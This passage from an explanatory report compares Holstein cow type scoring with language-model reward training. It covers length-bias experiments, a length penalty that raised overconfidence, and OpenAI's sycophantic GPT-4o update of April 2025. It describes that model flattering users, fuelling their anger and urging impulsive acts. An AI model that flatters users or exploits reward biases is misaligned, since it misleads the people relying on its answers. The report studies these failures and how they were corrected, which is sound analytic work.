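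The researchers also tested length, with less expected results, by padding correct answers to school math problems from about 171 words to 477. The older model scored the padded answers higher, but several newer ones scored them lower and sometimes rated a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had tried to remove the bias toward length and had overcorrected.

Correcting one bias can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in an answer. They repeated the training four times at each setting. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice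 questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same, so the penalty caused the shift.

A developer could easily miss this, because developers usually test the corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers, and a language model trained with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer cannot use any score on the fixed set to distinguish a real correction from a bias that has moved to another feature. They reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend checking the answers that the trained model writes, and tracking length, confidence and flattery together.

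### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

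An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 3 points from a flattering answer and users' thumbs add 5. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs have 20%, flattery costs the model

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 points

With a 60/40 split, it gains 0.2 points. Training would first discourage flattery and then encourage it, even though the main signal had not changed. A selection index works the same way, since more weight on one trait leaves less for the others.

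Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. But the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. The company released the model based on the trial results, and later called this "the wrong call".

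By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behavior even when user trials look good.

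Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly went against the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Spec has a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI is candid about its decision to launch, but its account is an early self-assessment with no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed compared with the other changes. OpenAI says only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift.

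### Cow scoring and AI training side by side

The nearest published comparison is with foxes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959, and how within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. It reports that unwanted traits can spread in a language model in the same way while developers reward something else. No one seems to have compared AI training with the scoring of dairy cows, so that comparison is this report's own.

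| | Holstein scoring | Training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| What people wanted | Cows that give a lot of milk and last | Correct and useful answers |
| What the raters saw | Open ribs, lean thighs, sharp withers | Length, lists, confident tone, agreement |
| How the score steered selection | Cows' scores set their fathers' PTAs for type, and breeders chose bulls on them | Raters' choices set the reward model's scores, and training favors high-scoring answers |
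| Which harm went unscored | Late pregnancy and disease | Wrong answers, and support for harmful impulses |
| How people found the harm | Geneticists matched body scores with calving and treatment records | Researchers ran controlled tests, and OpenAI watched users' reactions |
| How they corrected it | Breeders selected directly on fertility and health | OpenAI withdrew the update and promised new tests, and researchers adjust reward models |

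The mathematics is also similar. The foxes paper uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form makes the change in a trait's average equal to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. The rule for correlated responses in cattle is a version of this. From the formula for the trained model, one can derive an approximate rule for AI:

change in a feature's average ≈ covariance of the feature with the reward / β

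In the long-answer example, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.10. With β = 0.5, the predicted rise is 0.20, close to the actual rise of 0.19 (from 50% to 69%). In both cows and language models, selecting for a higher score also increases traits that are positively correlated with it, even if no one records them.

Cattle judges and AI raters both mostly made comparisons. Like a show judge who prefers the leaner cow, a rater who picks the longer of two answers doesn't show how long is too long. A reward model could learn that limit only if raters saw answers that were too long and rejected them. Holstein Association USA eventually built a similar limit on sharpness into its new composite.

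Written standards did little to prevent harm in either case. The show scorecard called for suitable body condition but didn't count thinness as a defect. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company didn't test for it before launching the new GPT-4o. Collecting more ratings from the same groups would not have revealed the harm, because breeders liked their angular cows and the users in OpenAI's trial liked the new model.

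### How AI training differs from cattle breeding

Angularity is partly a result of giving milk, so a judge who favored lean cows was rewarding a by-product of what farmers wanted. Length and a confident tone can likewise be by-products of a good answer, since thorough answers tend to need more words than careless ones and people who know a subject often sound sure of it. But a language model can write at any length and in any tone whether or not it has the facts right, so these features are likely to become less reliable signs of quality soon after training begins to reward them. In Holsteins, by contrast, the genetic correlation between dairy form and milk yield was still about 0.5 after decades of selection.

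Agreement with the user is an intermediate case, because users are often right. Fein and colleagues tried to remove a reward model's bias toward agreement by finding the direction in its internal calculations that corresponded to agreement and subtracting it. The same method worked well for length and hedging, but they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. Breeders had a similar problem because selecting against sharpness also tends to lower milk yield, but they could offset the loss by selecting for milk.

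The two cases also differ in how the harm arises. Open ribs don't hurt a cow, but they share a genetic basis with traits that do, and selection for milk would have caused most of the harm anyway. Flattery, which raters reward, is itself harmful to a chatbot's users, so ending that reward should help them far more than ending the reward for sharpness could have helped Holsteins.

Some harms in AI do resemble those in dairy cattle. In the length experiment, overconfidence arose although nobody had asked for it. The foxes paper warns that unwanted traits can spread even when the reward for the task is correct, which would be the counterpart of breeding cows for milk alone.

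Developers can break such links more easily than breeders can. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the chosen answer beat a rejected answer rewritten to exaggerate one of the features. Disagreement between the model's judgments and people's fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, although for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. A breeder who wants open ribs but not thinness has to find bulls with that combination, then wait years to see their daughters in milk.

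The same ability to rewrite an answer makes AI experiments cleaner, because researchers can change an answer's tone, keep its content and see whether the score changes. Geneticists can't produce a copy of a cow with more fat and the same genes for everything else, so Dechow and others had to infer the effect from half-sisters.

The largest difference in the cows' favor is that breeders had milk records, so they had little need to use sharpness as a sign of yield. AI developers can likewise check answers in math and programming, but nobody has a comparable measure of good advice to a person in distress. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the reward model as at best correlated with the quality developers want, and for many tasks they have no better measure to replace it.

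A developer can measure a particular harm without being able to measure overall quality. The test with wrong suggestions needs only factual questions with known answers. Breeders, similarly, could improve fertility by selecting on calving and insemination records. Ag Proud dates the turning point in US cow fertility to 2000, while UW–Madison Extension puts the end of the decline in the mid-2000s. A developer who tests for sycophancy and rewards its absence takes the same approach, but only to the kinds of flattery the test can detect.

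AI systems can be changed quickly, which makes mistakes both larger and easier to reverse. A popular bull's daughters are born over many years, but OpenAI finished releasing the ChatGPT update in two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had kept the old version and could restore it in about 24 hours. Holstein breeders could not bring back an earlier herd, and could only change the next generation by choosing different bulls.

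The two cases also differ in who is harmed. A farmer with angular cows eventually lost money himself on cows that conceived late or got sick, even if he couldn't trace the losses to their looks. A user who gets a flattering answer may never learn that it was wrong, and may give it a thumbs-up.
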